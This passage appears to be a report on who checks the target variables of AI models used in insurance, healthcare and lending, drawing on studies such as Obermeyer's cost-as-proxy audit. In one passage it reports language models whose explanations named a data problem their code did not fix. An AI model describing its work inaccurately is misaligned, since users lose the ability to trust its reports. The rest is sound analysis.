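# Who checks that an AI model answers the right question: human oversight in insurance, healthcare and finance

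## What a problem definition is, and who handles it

Insurers, hospitals and banks use AI models to help decide who gets cover, who gets care first and who gets credit. A typical model takes what the organisation knows about one person and returns a number, a category or a recommendation. An employee usually looks at the result before the organisation acts on it. People call this human oversight, and firms commonly cite it when asked who is in control.

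The employee is normally asked only whether an output is right for a particular person. Someone else, perhaps years earlier, decided what the model should predict. If that decision was poor, the employee can check every output carefully and still help to run a bad process.

This section uses three invented cases. In the first, a 45-year-old woman applies for a twenty-year life insurance policy. To decide whether to cover her and at what price, the insurer wants to know how likely she is to die before the policy ends. Nobody can look that up, so the insurer trained its model on whether former customers had died within five years of buying a policy, which it could look up. If her score is low, the insurer offers her the standard price without a medical examination. If it is high, the insurer sends her file to an underwriter, the employee who judges insurance risks.

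The nurse in charge of a hospital ward has to decide which patient needs a doctor now, so she needs to know who is getting worse in a way that early treatment could change. Hospital records don't contain this information, so a model instead predicts each patient's risk of being transferred to intensive care within 24 hours. It recalculates the risk every 15 minutes, and when a patient's risk passes a threshold, an alert appears and the nurse calls the doctor on duty.

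In the third case, a man wants to borrow money for a car. The bank has to decide whether to lend, and it cares about his ability to repay. Its model predicts whether he will fall 90 days behind on payments within two years. The bank's system approves applicants with low predicted risk at once, refuses those with high risk and passes the middle group to a credit officer.

### The parts of a problem definition

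Insurers, clinicians and lenders care about an applicant's life expectancy, a patient's treatable decline and a borrower's ability to repay, but they cannot observe these directly. Social scientists call such a thing a construct. The target variable is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict, such as death within five years, transfer within 24 hours, or 90 days of arrears. A target variable that stands in for a construct is a proxy. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants "good" employees and settles for high predicted sales, because sales are easier to monitor than whether someone is personable. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, mention a data scientist who predicts the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they need.

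Most models of this sort rely on a proxy, so finding one is not a problem in itself. How closely the proxy matches the construct matters more. A measure of death within five years can miss a slow disease that may well kill within twenty. If ward staff rescue a patient without a transfer to intensive care, the patient appears in the data as someone who was never in danger. Transfers also depend on whether intensive care has a free bed. A borrower who skips meals to keep up his payments looks the same in the data as one who pays easily. If gaps like these change who gets what, the model has the wrong target. Finding out whether they do requires evidence beyond the definition itself.

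A problem definition covers more than the target. Guerdan and colleagues separate the prediction task, which runs from input data to a target variable, from the problem formulation, which connects that task to the goals behind it and includes how a prediction becomes a decision. In this wider sense, a problem definition covers which decision a model supports, what it predicts, for whom, and how the prediction leads to action. Two models can share a target but have different problem definitions. A bank could use its arrears score to refuse people a loan or to offer them a smaller one, and an error that is tolerable when it only reduces the loan may be serious when it leads to a refusal.

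A system's intended purpose (called "intended use" in American device law) is the use that its maker declares for it. It determines what testers test the system against, but it can be much vaguer than a problem definition. For example, "Helps staff to identify patients at risk of deterioration" is an acceptable intended purpose, but it leaves open what the model predicts.

### A wrong answer and a wrong question

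Suppose the ward model gives each of a thousand patients a 3% risk of transfer to intensive care, and a hundred of them are transferred. Its predictions are inaccurate, and better data or a better fit might help. Now suppose its predictions are excellent, but the patients who gain most from an early visit are those whom staff can treat on the ward. The hospital has then chosen the wrong outcome to predict, because the alerts direct doctors towards patients who will go to intensive care whatever happens and away from some whom a quick visit would have helped.

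Statisticians have had a name for the second mistake, an "error of the third kind", for nearly seventy years. The first two kinds, which statistics students learn early, are errors in testing a hypothesis: seeing an effect that is not there and missing one that is. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, defined the third as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States and drew most of his examples from his own work advising researchers.

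In one of Kimball's examples, a researcher telephones a statistician friend to ask how to test whether two correlations are equal. The friend names a standard method for correlations from separate samples. Later, at a seminar, the statistician learns that both correlations came from the same observations and shared a variable, so the method did not apply. In another example, an engineer brings a busy statistician a list of particle sizes and asks how to estimate their distribution when his equipment misses the smallest ones. The statistician hands him a paper on that subject. But the engineer's method had fixed the sizes in advance, and he had measured the percentage of particles above each one, so the list was not a sample of particle sizes. He notices the problem only because a figure he computes falls far outside the range of a printed table. Kimball thought the error could easily have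 gone unnoticed indefinitely.

He blamed such errors on poor communication on both sides. The researcher may think the statistician knows too little about the subject to follow a full explanation, may not have his own ideas straight, or may not want to take up anyone's time. The statistician, in turn, fails to ask. Most of this also applies when a head of underwriting brings a problem to a data science team.

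In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, presented to the Royal Statistical Society, Hand (1994) took up Kimball's phrase and argued that turning the client's concern into a statistical question is among the hardest parts of an analysis, and that client and statistician share the responsibility for it. Writing later in Significance, a statistics magazine, he recalls the American baseball strike of 1994, when owners and players disagreed about the average salary. If the players used the median and the owners the mean, they could both be correct, and better arithmetic would not have settled the disagreement. The median describes the player in the middle, while the mean, multiplied by the number of players, gives the wage bill. Hand also passes on a remark attributed to the statistician George Box, that replacing the real problem with one that can be solved is a big approximation, and solving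 the replacement involves only a small one.

The idea has travelled. Schwartz and Carpenter applied it to public health, using homelessness as one example: the reasons why one person and not another becomes homeless may differ from the reasons why homelessness varies between populations or periods. (Readers will also meet "type III error" with other meanings. Hand himself mentions one, picking the worse of two treatments as the better.)

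Kimball's definition assumes that the answer is right. In practice, an organisation can answer the wrong question, get the answer wrong, or do both, and avoiding one mistake doesn't show that it has avoided the other. It therefore needs to check both the answer and the question, and the practical issue is who checks the question.

### Who gets which question

Many people handle a model used in insurance, healthcare or lending. The table lists the usual roles and the question each one normally gets. Job titles vary, and in a small firm one person may hold several roles.

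| Role | Who that might be | The question they normally get |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, who asks for the model and owns the decision it serves | Head of life underwriting, medical director, head of consumer lending | What do we want to improve, and is it worth the cost? |
| Developer | Data scientists, in-house or at a vendor | Can we predict the target variable well with the data we have? |
| Validator | Specialists who ideally had no part in building the model | Is the model sound, and does it fit its stated purpose? |
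| Approver | A committee or a senior executive | Are the remaining risks acceptable, and may we start using it? |
| Case reviewer | Underwriter, clinician, claims physician, credit officer | Is this output right for this person? |
| Person affected | Applicant, patient, borrower | Do you accept the decision, or do you want to contest it? |
| Regulator | Insurance commissioner, device authority, bank supervisor | Does the firm follow the rules? |

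The right-hand column includes parts of the question "Is this the right thing to predict?" but not the whole question. The sponsor knows what the business or the ward is trying to achieve but may never look at the data. The developer knows the data and often ends up choosing the target. The validator's question comes closest because it includes fitness for a purpose, though much depends on whether the stated purpose mentions the construct or only the target. Some validators will challenge the stated purpose, while others will take it as given.

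Case reviewers meet more of the people the model assesses than anyone else in the table, and they may be the first to see someone whom the model plainly does not suit. But they handle one case at a time, and their main tool is the override, a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. An override changes the outcome for one applicant but does not change the target the model uses for the next.

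Buying a model from outside puts the sponsor and the developer even further apart. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance and pensions authority, found that insurers rely heavily on third-party providers for generative AI, which produces text or images. Insurers either buy finished products or build on models that others have trained. A sponsor may then never meet the developer, which would rule out Kimball's remedy of patient and persistent questioning.

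### Forms of human oversight

Human involvement can mean quite different jobs. In the lightest use of a model, a person makes the decision and treats the output as advice, as when the underwriter reads the whole file, looks at the score and makes up her own mind. In a second arrangement, the system drafts each decision and a person approves it, as when a credit officer signs off every recommended refusal. In a third, the system acts by itself while a person monitors the results and can intervene, as with the bank's instant approvals.

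Advice, approval and monitoring differ in practice in what happens if the person does nothing. With advice, no decision is made until a person makes one. With approval, the decision waits, but the system has already proposed one and the person can accept it with one click. With monitoring, the system's decision goes through. Automation bias can occur in all three. It is the tendency to accept automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

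Policy papers often use another set of labels. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes a human "in the loop", who takes an active part in the system's decisions and corrects its outputs, a human "on the loop", who supervises a low-risk system and steps in when something seems wrong, and a human "in command", who keeps ultimate authority over the system's objectives. Of the three, only the human in command clearly has a say over the problem definition. Yet the paper's example of this role is again case review, with a researcher who reviews an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial and approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. The two roles are easy to confuse, and an organisation that confuses them can believe that someone is in charge of the objective when that person only sees outputs.

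### Predictive models, language models and how many organisations use them

A predictive model's target is a column in its training data, so somebody with access can find it and ask what it records. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no such column for the task at hand. Their makers train them to continue text and then to give responses that people find useful. When an insurer uses one to read medical reports, the target comes partly from the prompt (the written instruction) and partly from a use policy (the firm's rules on what staff may do with the result). The prompt "List anything in this report that matters for the applicant's life expectancy" is most of a problem definition, but the hard part is defining "matters".

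One advantage is that a sponsor who could never read a training file can read a prompt. The question also becomes very easy to change. An underwriter who rewords the instruction has done part of the developer's job, quite possibly without any validator or approver hearing of it. There may also be no recorded outcome to compare with the list the model returns. Firms can combine the two kinds of model, using a language model to pull facts out of documents and a predictive model to score them, but they then have two questions to get right.

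Both kinds are in wide use. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2025) reports that 84% of the 93 American health insurers that state regulators surveyed between November 2024 and January 2025 were using AI or machine learning in some form. Not all of this is new technology. Humphreys (2025) explains in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that the survey deliberately counted generalised linear models, a long-established family of regression methods. He also breaks down the results for prior authorisation, where an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. For individual policies, 52 companies reported AI in connection with approvals and 9 in connection with denials. In Europe, EIOPA found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers were using generative AI, including for underwriting assistants, though most of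 them were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

The American Hospital Association's 2024 survey found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within the electronic health record. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% used generative AI in the record and another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year.

The EBA (2025), the EU's banking supervisory authority, lists creditworthiness assessment and credit scoring among the uses of AI. The survey behind its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which 85 banks answered, covered 19 uses, including credit scoring. For each use, banks could tick supervised learning, the usual method for a predictive model with a fixed target. They could also tick general-purpose AI, which the EBA defines by its capability to serve a variety of purposes.

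## How a business or clinical question becomes a target variable

Before a bank can train a credit model, its staff must decide what the model should predict. Guides to data science put this decision at the start of a project. CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted, begins with "business understanding", in which the team learns what the business wants and converts it into a technical problem. Passi and Barocas call that conversion "underspecified in the extreme". In practice, teams revisit the decision several times, often after seeing how well a first model works.

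Take the invented life insurer again. A project there might run like this, with chances to check the choice along the way:

1. The head of life underwriting asks for faster decisions without more early deaths among customers. A colleague can already ask which decision the model will change and what will happen to applicants with high scores.
2. She and the developers agree on what they want to know, which is how likely an applicant is to die before the policy ends.
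3. A developer searches the company's records for a stand-in and finds deaths within five years of purchase. An actuary or a doctor could now compare the two and list the diseases that kill later.
4. The developer trains a trial model. If it predicts poorly, he may switch to "death or serious illness within five years", which gives him more cases to learn from. Someone should then compare the new target with the original twenty-year question, and not just with the target it replaced.
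5. A committee reviews the finished model. It can still reject the target, but by then the insurer has paid for the work.

Checking a target takes the least work after developers have proposed it and before they train a model. The check is easiest to miss after a disappointing trial, because a change of target can look like a technical repair.

### From good leads to a credit score of 500

Passi and Barocas studied how a business question becomes a target variable at an American e-commerce and media company they call DataVector. One of them worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, taking notes and interviewing colleagues. All the names in their account are pseudonyms.

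CarCorp, a DataVector subsidiary, collected the details of people who wanted to finance a car but had poor credit scores or short credit histories. It sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. Brian, a project manager at CarCorp, wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

His colleagues disagreed about what quality meant. Some looked at the person's salary, while others looked at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team did agree that a good lead brought the dealer business, and it narrowed this down to whether the person could get finance, or "financeability". Since each dealer had its own approval process, the business team and the data scientists then defined a good lead as one that a particular dealer would finance, so the task became matching people with dealers.

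To do that, the data scientists needed to know whom dealers had approved in the past. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but dealers had little incentive to share their decisions, and few did. The data scientists said they could not do the matching without this data and told the business team to invest in collecting it. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

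Credit scores looked promising because they weigh heavily in dealers' decisions, but CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads. American law barred it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people had no reason to give consent to a company that didn't lend. So the business team asked whether the data scientists could predict scores for the other 90%.

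Even the scores that CarCorp had were only ranges, and its sources drew the ranges differently. One might use 476–525 and another 451–500. Alex, a data scientist, began to reconcile them, but the business analysts offered him a shortcut. Market analysis and some word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval, so the target became a yes-or-no variable for whether a person's score was above 500.

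The shortcut didn't solve the problem, because many people fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles the cutoff. Alex's models sorted them little better than chance. Adding free tax data by postal area didn't help. Data from Experian, a credit bureau, might have helped, but he couldn't tell without buying it, and the team decided not to. The project stopped two months later.

Alex blamed the data. Ron, a business analyst, thought that his side had perhaps expected "magic" and that people have bad credit for too many different reasons. By then, Ron was explaining why it is hard to separate low credit scores from slightly higher ones, which was quite different from what Brian had asked for.

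Passi and Barocas do not describe anyone approving the final question. Brian set the goal. The business team chose financeability, and both teams settled on dealers' decisions. The data scientists ruled those out for lack of data, so the business team proposed credit scores, and its analysts supplied the cut-off of 500. Each change made sense as a response to the previous problem. But even a perfect model of the final target could have sent someone with a score of 510 to a dealer who would refuse her, and held back someone with 480 whom another dealer would have financed. The claim about the cut-off also became more absolute. The analysts thought a higher score made approval more likely, while Alex said that below 500 a dealer would "simply kill the deal".

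Poor accuracy stopped the project, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone would have objected to an accurate version. The case covers one project at CarCorp, which sold leads and did not itself lend, so it can't show how common the pattern is among banks or insurers. The researchers say they saw similar dynamics in other projects at DataVector. They also warn against assuming that the earlier target was fairer. Matching would have repeated dealers' existing preferences, whereas the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people unlike those they had financed before. The staff did not explicitly debate either effect.

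### How predictability displaces validity

In late 2023, Guerdan and colleagues looked for the same process by interviewing 15 data scientists, seven from healthcare and eight from education, about past projects and an invented one. The interviewees weighed five criteria when they chose a target. They wanted one that was valid, meaning that it captured the construct, and that a model could predict. They also wanted it to be simple enough to explain and maintain, usable in other schools or clinics, and feasible with the staff and data available.

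When a target fell short, the data scientists had five ways to change it. Some borrowed a definition from an earlier project, combined several outcomes into one, or swapped one outcome for another. Others used a measure that was easy to collect and checked it against the few good measurements they had, or refined the rules for what counts as a case. One data scientist went through 20 to 30 rounds with a vet to define diseases in animal health records, correcting the rules each time an animal was misclassified.

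Most of this is sensible work with limited data, and it can improve a target. But the people Guerdan and colleagues interviewed treated accuracy and validity differently. One would proceed only if a model reached an AU-ROC of 0.7. AU-ROC is the chance that the model scores a random person who had the outcome higher than a random person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No single number measures validity, so a team has to judge it by combining several kinds of evidence, and the interviewees were often willing to accept flaws. If a valid target scores 0.65 and a less valid one scores 0.75, a team with a fixed cut-off for accuracy and a flexible standard for validity will tend to choose the less valid target. The researchers call the gradual loosening of a standard "standard erosion", and they saw signs of it in several projects.

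A researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with a cardiovascular outcome, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the biomarkers already in the data. Kidney function was easier to predict accurately, but partly because the model's inputs overlapped with the definition of its target. The researcher accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

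Giving up some relevance for accuracy can be the right choice, as long as someone weighs the loss. Doctors would like twelve hours' warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a model that reliably gives three or six hours' warning may help patients more.

One data scientist interviewed for the study abandoned a project after finding that its data didn't fit the clinical question. The team's model predicted coeliac test results with good accuracy and was meant to flag patients at risk in a general clinic. But only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results, so the model had learned little about everyone else. The project had strong support, and the accuracy figures didn't reveal the flaw. The team found it because this data scientist happened to read biostatistics. That is a fragile safeguard, and the researchers can't tell how often it fails because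 they interviewed only data scientists, whom they recruited through their own networks.

### When software helps to choose

Software that trains models in seconds lets a team compare many more targets. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) tested how this affects people's choices. The 48 participants were students who had taken at least a machine learning course or tutorial. Each played a data scientist at a university during the COVID-19 pandemic and had to find students who needed therapy in one task and students who needed tutoring in another.

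For each task, the participants chose one or two of ten yes-or-no survey answers to define the target, which gave 55 possible targets. In the therapy task, "frequently feel worried about mental health" was close to the goal, while frequent hand-washing was not. The researchers set up both tasks so that the more relevant answers were generally harder to predict. After each choice, the software trained a model and reported its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it identified.

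Each participant used two of four versions of the software. One version made no suggestions, and the other three ranked the candidate targets by relevance to the goal, by sensitivity, or by both. The software estimated relevance by comparing each target's wording with the goal's.

People who had no suggestions, or a ranking by sensitivity, picked targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. Having no suggestions lowered relevance by 1.16 standard deviations compared with the combined ranking, a large effect. These participants tended to start with relevant targets and move to less relevant ones as they tried to improve their scores, which Guo and colleagues call "performance bias". They do not seem to have noticed, since participants rated their final choices "moderately relevant" whichever version they used. One recalled seeing that some targets had higher sensitivity, thinking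 again, and finding "a reason that this could be relevant".

These figures probably overstate the benefit of displaying relevance, because the researchers judged the results with the same score that the software had shown. When they used the participants' own comparisons of the targets, the gap between no suggestions and the combined ranking shrank to 0.75 standard deviations and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). The gap between the sensitivity ranking and the combined ranking remained significant, at 0.84. *Who Leads?*, an earlier experiment by the same group with 20 participants, also found that recommendations based on performance drew people towards misaligned targets. Experienced clinicians or underwriters might resist better than students, but neither experiment tested them.

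AI agents can now build a whole model from a written request, and the agent may then choose the target variable itself. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, includes a task that asks the agent to "predict value" when two columns in the data could plausibly be meant, so the agent has to choose one.

A subtler problem is that past decisions can change the outcomes in the data, as with the ward patient who looks safe in the records because staff rescued her. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without extra care for a patient with characteristics X. Ordinary training estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome given whatever staff decided at the time. One remedy is to train only on patients who did not get extra care. This works if the recorded characteristics account for why some patients got extra care and others did not, and if every kind of patient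 includes some who went without it.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for problems of this kind. When the prompt gave no hint, the six older models never addressed the issue in the healthcare and child-welfare tasks. The five newer models addressed it in 2% of healthcare responses, 23% of child-welfare responses and 78% of responses to an employment task. When the prompt spelled out the target, the key assumption and the procedure, success rose to 99–100%. For the newer models, a simple description of how decisions affect outcomes was nearly always enough, but someone had to know to include it in the prompt.

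Reading the model's explanation is not enough of a check. In 40% of the newer models' healthcare responses without a hint, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it. Some of these explanations made clear that the problem remained, which would help a reader who knew why it mattered. People may also defer to the software. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been told to favour.

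### A written record of the choice

A team could make these choices easier to check by writing them down. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the instruction "predict Y from X" leaves out who the prediction is about, what period it covers, what treatment or decision those people will receive in the meantime, how serious each kind of error would be, and how the result will be used. The team's record should cover all of these, along with the construct and the known gaps between it and the target.

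The definition of a target variable should also list what the model must not predict. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes reasonable proxies from impermissible ones, such as race or an outcome other than the intended one. A model can predict both kinds well, and a validator can test for this only if someone has named the impermissible proxy.

The table applies such a record to CarCorp's final target, using what Passi and Barocas report.

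| Entry in the record | What CarCorp could have written |
|---|---|
| Decision and action | Which leads to send to dealers; people below the cut-off may go to none |
| Construct | Whether this person will bring this dealer business |
| Target | Credit score above 500 |
| People and period | People with weak or short credit histories, when they ask about finance |
| Source of the data | Score ranges for about 10% of leads, from affiliates and outside agencies; the other 90% may differ |
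| Known gaps | Dealers have different rules; the dealer may not stock the right car; some dealers may finance people below 500 |
| Costs of error | A wrong "yes" wastes a dealer's time; a wrong "no" may cost someone a loan |
| Rejected target | Dealers' own decisions, because few dealers share them |
| Impermissible proxies | None named |
| Minimum standards for validity and accuracy | None reported |
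| Who proposed the latest change | Business analysts, to avoid reconciling the score ranges |
| Who approved the question | Nobody |

With the record, Brian would have seen "brings this dealer business" and "credit score above 500" side by side, though he would still have lacked the missing data. He could have invested in collecting dealers' decisions, as the data scientists advised, or stopped the project sooner. He could also have accepted the gap between the two, since a rough way of sorting sales leads may be good enough. A bank that wanted to use the same target to refuse loans should be much less willing to accept that gap.

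The developer is best placed to write the record, and the sponsor, who owns the decision, should sign it. The record could accompany the statement of purpose that bank supervisors already expect. When to sign is harder to settle. Some researchers want teams to fix the target before they train anything, but Guerdan and colleagues object that this would keep teams from using what they learn by working with the data. They suggest setting minimum standards for each criterion at the start and leaving the target open to change. The sponsor would then need to sign again whenever the target changed. At CarCorp, that would have meant asking Brian whether a credit score was what he had meant by quality.

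## How a model passes accuracy tests and still answers the wrong question

If nobody goes back to the sponsor, the next check is usually an accuracy test. The developers set aside some of their records before training, have the finished model predict the target for the people in those records, and compare its predictions with what happened to them. This is a good way to find out whether a model predicts its target, but it can't reveal that the target is wrong, because the developers score the predictions against that same target.

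### Splitting the error in two

Write X for what the organisation knows about a person, f(X) for the model's prediction, Y for the target variable and Y* for the construct, expressed in the same units as Y. E[Y | X] is the average of Y among people with characteristics X. Then:

f(X) − E[Y* | X] = (f(X) − E[Y | X]) + (E[Y | X] − E[Y* | X])

The two sides are equal because the right side only subtracts E[Y | X] and adds it back. The left side is the error that matters to the sponsor. The first bracket is the prediction error, the difference between the model's output and the average target. The second bracket is the target gap, the difference between the average target and the average construct.

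An accuracy test compares f(X) with Y, so it measures only the prediction error. More data or a better algorithm may shrink that error, but neither changes the target gap, which doesn't contain f.

Suppose a health insurer wants to give extra nursing support to the patients with the greatest need. It offers the support to patients whose predicted cost next year is at least $8,000, and its model predicts everyone's cost perfectly. Suppose also that need can be counted in units. Patients in group A receive $1,000 of care per unit of need. Patients in group B live further from clinics and receive $700 per unit.

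A patient in group A gets the extra support once her need reaches 8, but a patient in group B has to reach $8,000 ÷ $700, or about 11.4. A group B patient with a need of 11 costs $7,700 and doesn't qualify, while a much healthier group A patient with a need of 8 gets a nurse. If a unit of need is worth $1,000 of care, the group B patient's need comes to $11,000, so her target gap is −$3,300 even though her prediction error is zero. This can happen without the model having her group as an input, because her past bills already reflect it.

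A target gap does harm when it differs between people. If everyone received $700 of care per unit of need, cost and need would put patients in the same order, and the insurer could correct for the gap by lowering its threshold. The same model can also be right for a different decision. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) lists pricing and reserving (setting money aside for future claims) among the decisions that actuarial projections can inform, but warns that predicted spending alone may be a poor way to choose who gets extra care. When the insurer sets reserves, it needs to predict cost, so there is no target gap.

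### The health score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed this happening in a real product. American health systems and insurers used a commercial score to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assessed about 200 million people a year.

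Outsiders rarely see both a commercial model's workings and the patients' later health. The researchers had both, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who corrected only a small part of the bias described below.

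The score predicted cost well, so an auditor who tested only for that would have found little to object to. At the median score, patients' later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

The researchers then compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. This count depends on doctors' diagnoses, so they also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, higher cholesterol and more severe anaemia.

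The explanation was the same as in the invented example. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Black patients had fewer operations in hospital and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Since everyone in the study had insurance, the researchers point to barriers other than coverage, such as transport, work and childcare, and to patients' trust in doctors and how doctors treat them.

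The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation that replaced the least sick White patients above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the disparity, but a hospital shouldn't expect a new model to achieve the same increase, because the simulation used illness recorded during the year that the score was meant to predict.

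A second experiment gives a better idea of what a new target can do. The researchers trained three models on the hospital's own data, changing only the target. One target was "avoidable" costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs that the top 3% account for | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
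| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models was best at finding what its developers had trained it to find, but none was bad at finding what the other two were trained to find. A developer could have defended any of them as accurate. Yet the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was nearly twice as high with one model as with another.

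The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then worked on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Cost was a reasonable choice, because care management is partly meant to save money and cost data are complete and easy to get. The whole industry also judged its products by how well they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries used that measure of accuracy when it compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one. Such a comparison could rank the algorithms but could not have found a fault that all ten shared.

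Illness is also an imperfect target. The hospital wants to enrol the people the programme would help most, and it assumes that these are the people with the greatest needs. But an extra nurse may not be able to help some very sick patients. To test the assumption, the hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by offering places to eligible people at random.

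### What later work added

Each training record has a "label", the recorded value of the target. Label bias is a systematic difference between the label and the construct it is meant to measure. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that models trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely, and that this is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. Most tests measure prediction error, and the equation above suggests that a model trained on a biased label may have none.

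Label bias also undermines the usual advice to give a model all the data available. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that an extra input can improve a model's predictions of the outcome it is trained on while worsening its predictions of what that outcome stands for. Their main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a more heavily policed area. If area has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. Adding neighbourhood to the model correctly raises that person's predicted risk of arrest but wrongly makes them look more likely to offend.

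In the notation used here, let Z be the extra input and X the inputs already in the model. If the prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out lowers the average squared error against the construct whenever

sign(E[Cov(Y*, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(Y, Z | X)])

In words, among people with the same X, Z rises with the target Y and falls with the construct Y*, or the reverse. The same holds if Z is on average unrelated to the construct but still changes the prediction. If the target differs from the construct only by random noise, the usual advice that more inputs help still applies. Developers can calculate the relation between Z and Y from their data, but they generally can't calculate the relation between Z and Y*, so they need somebody who knows how the data came about.

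Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released in place of the confidential ones. One model used all 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the number of places in the programme. It also selected more Black patients. A hospital that has to use cost as its target can therefore still reduce the harm by removing these inputs.

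A further audit of the synthetic records shows how an average can hide the problem even when the auditor has a measure of health. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. Across all patients, the average prediction was 1.35 conditions and the observed average was 1.36. The audit then grouped patients with similar medical histories. In the sickest group, about a third of the records, the prediction was too low by 0.78 conditions. In the four healthier groups it was too high by between 0.19 and 0.72, so the errors nearly cancelled out overall. For the 3% of records with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, the prediction was 4.3 conditions, but the patients had 7.7.

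The audit also found two reasons why Black patients lost out. First, 49% of their records were in the sickest group, where the score was too low for everyone, compared with 33% of White patients' records. Second, within that group, the score underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. When Modenesi and colleagues trained a model on health instead of cost, they detected no error in any group, although a small overall racial gap of 0.13 conditions remained. Their cost model also overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions relative to men's, which a check on race alone would have missed. These results come from synthetic data and may not apply exactly to the original patients.

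All of this depended on having a second measure. Modenesi and colleagues note that an audit against the recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, sets three conditions for an independent measure of need. It should not be calculated from the target or from the data behind the target. A clinician should be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. It should also come from outside the data that feed the model. Laboratory results meet these conditions better than a count of diagnoses does, because the commercial score already used diagnosis codes. Until a hospital has a measure that qualifies, *RISED* recommends treating the audit as informative only.

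Another method compares possible targets in advance. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a metric based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed clearly between Black and White patients when the target was total cost, but not detectably when it was chronic conditions. This comparison could have given a developer reason to avoid cost as a target, if someone had suggested chronic conditions as an alternative.

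Sometimes a reader can spot the problem without any data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) lists 11 questions, starting with whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The paper applies the list to four common models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. All four raised concern on the first question because a return to hospital measures use of care. Someone who is just as ill may stay at home because they have no insurance or no hospital nearby. Other researchers had already tested all four models on new populations, but none of those tests had compared results for Black and White patients.

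### Copying underwriters instead of predicting deaths

A life insurer may wait many years to learn whether it misjudged a customer, but it has an underwriter's decision on every application within weeks. That decision puts the applicant in a risk class, which sets the price. Developers with too little data on deaths to train a model have a reason to train it on the risk classes instead. In 2015, the American insurer Prudential set a task like this in a public contest on Kaggle, a data science website. Contestants had to predict an eight-level variable related to the company's final decision on each application.

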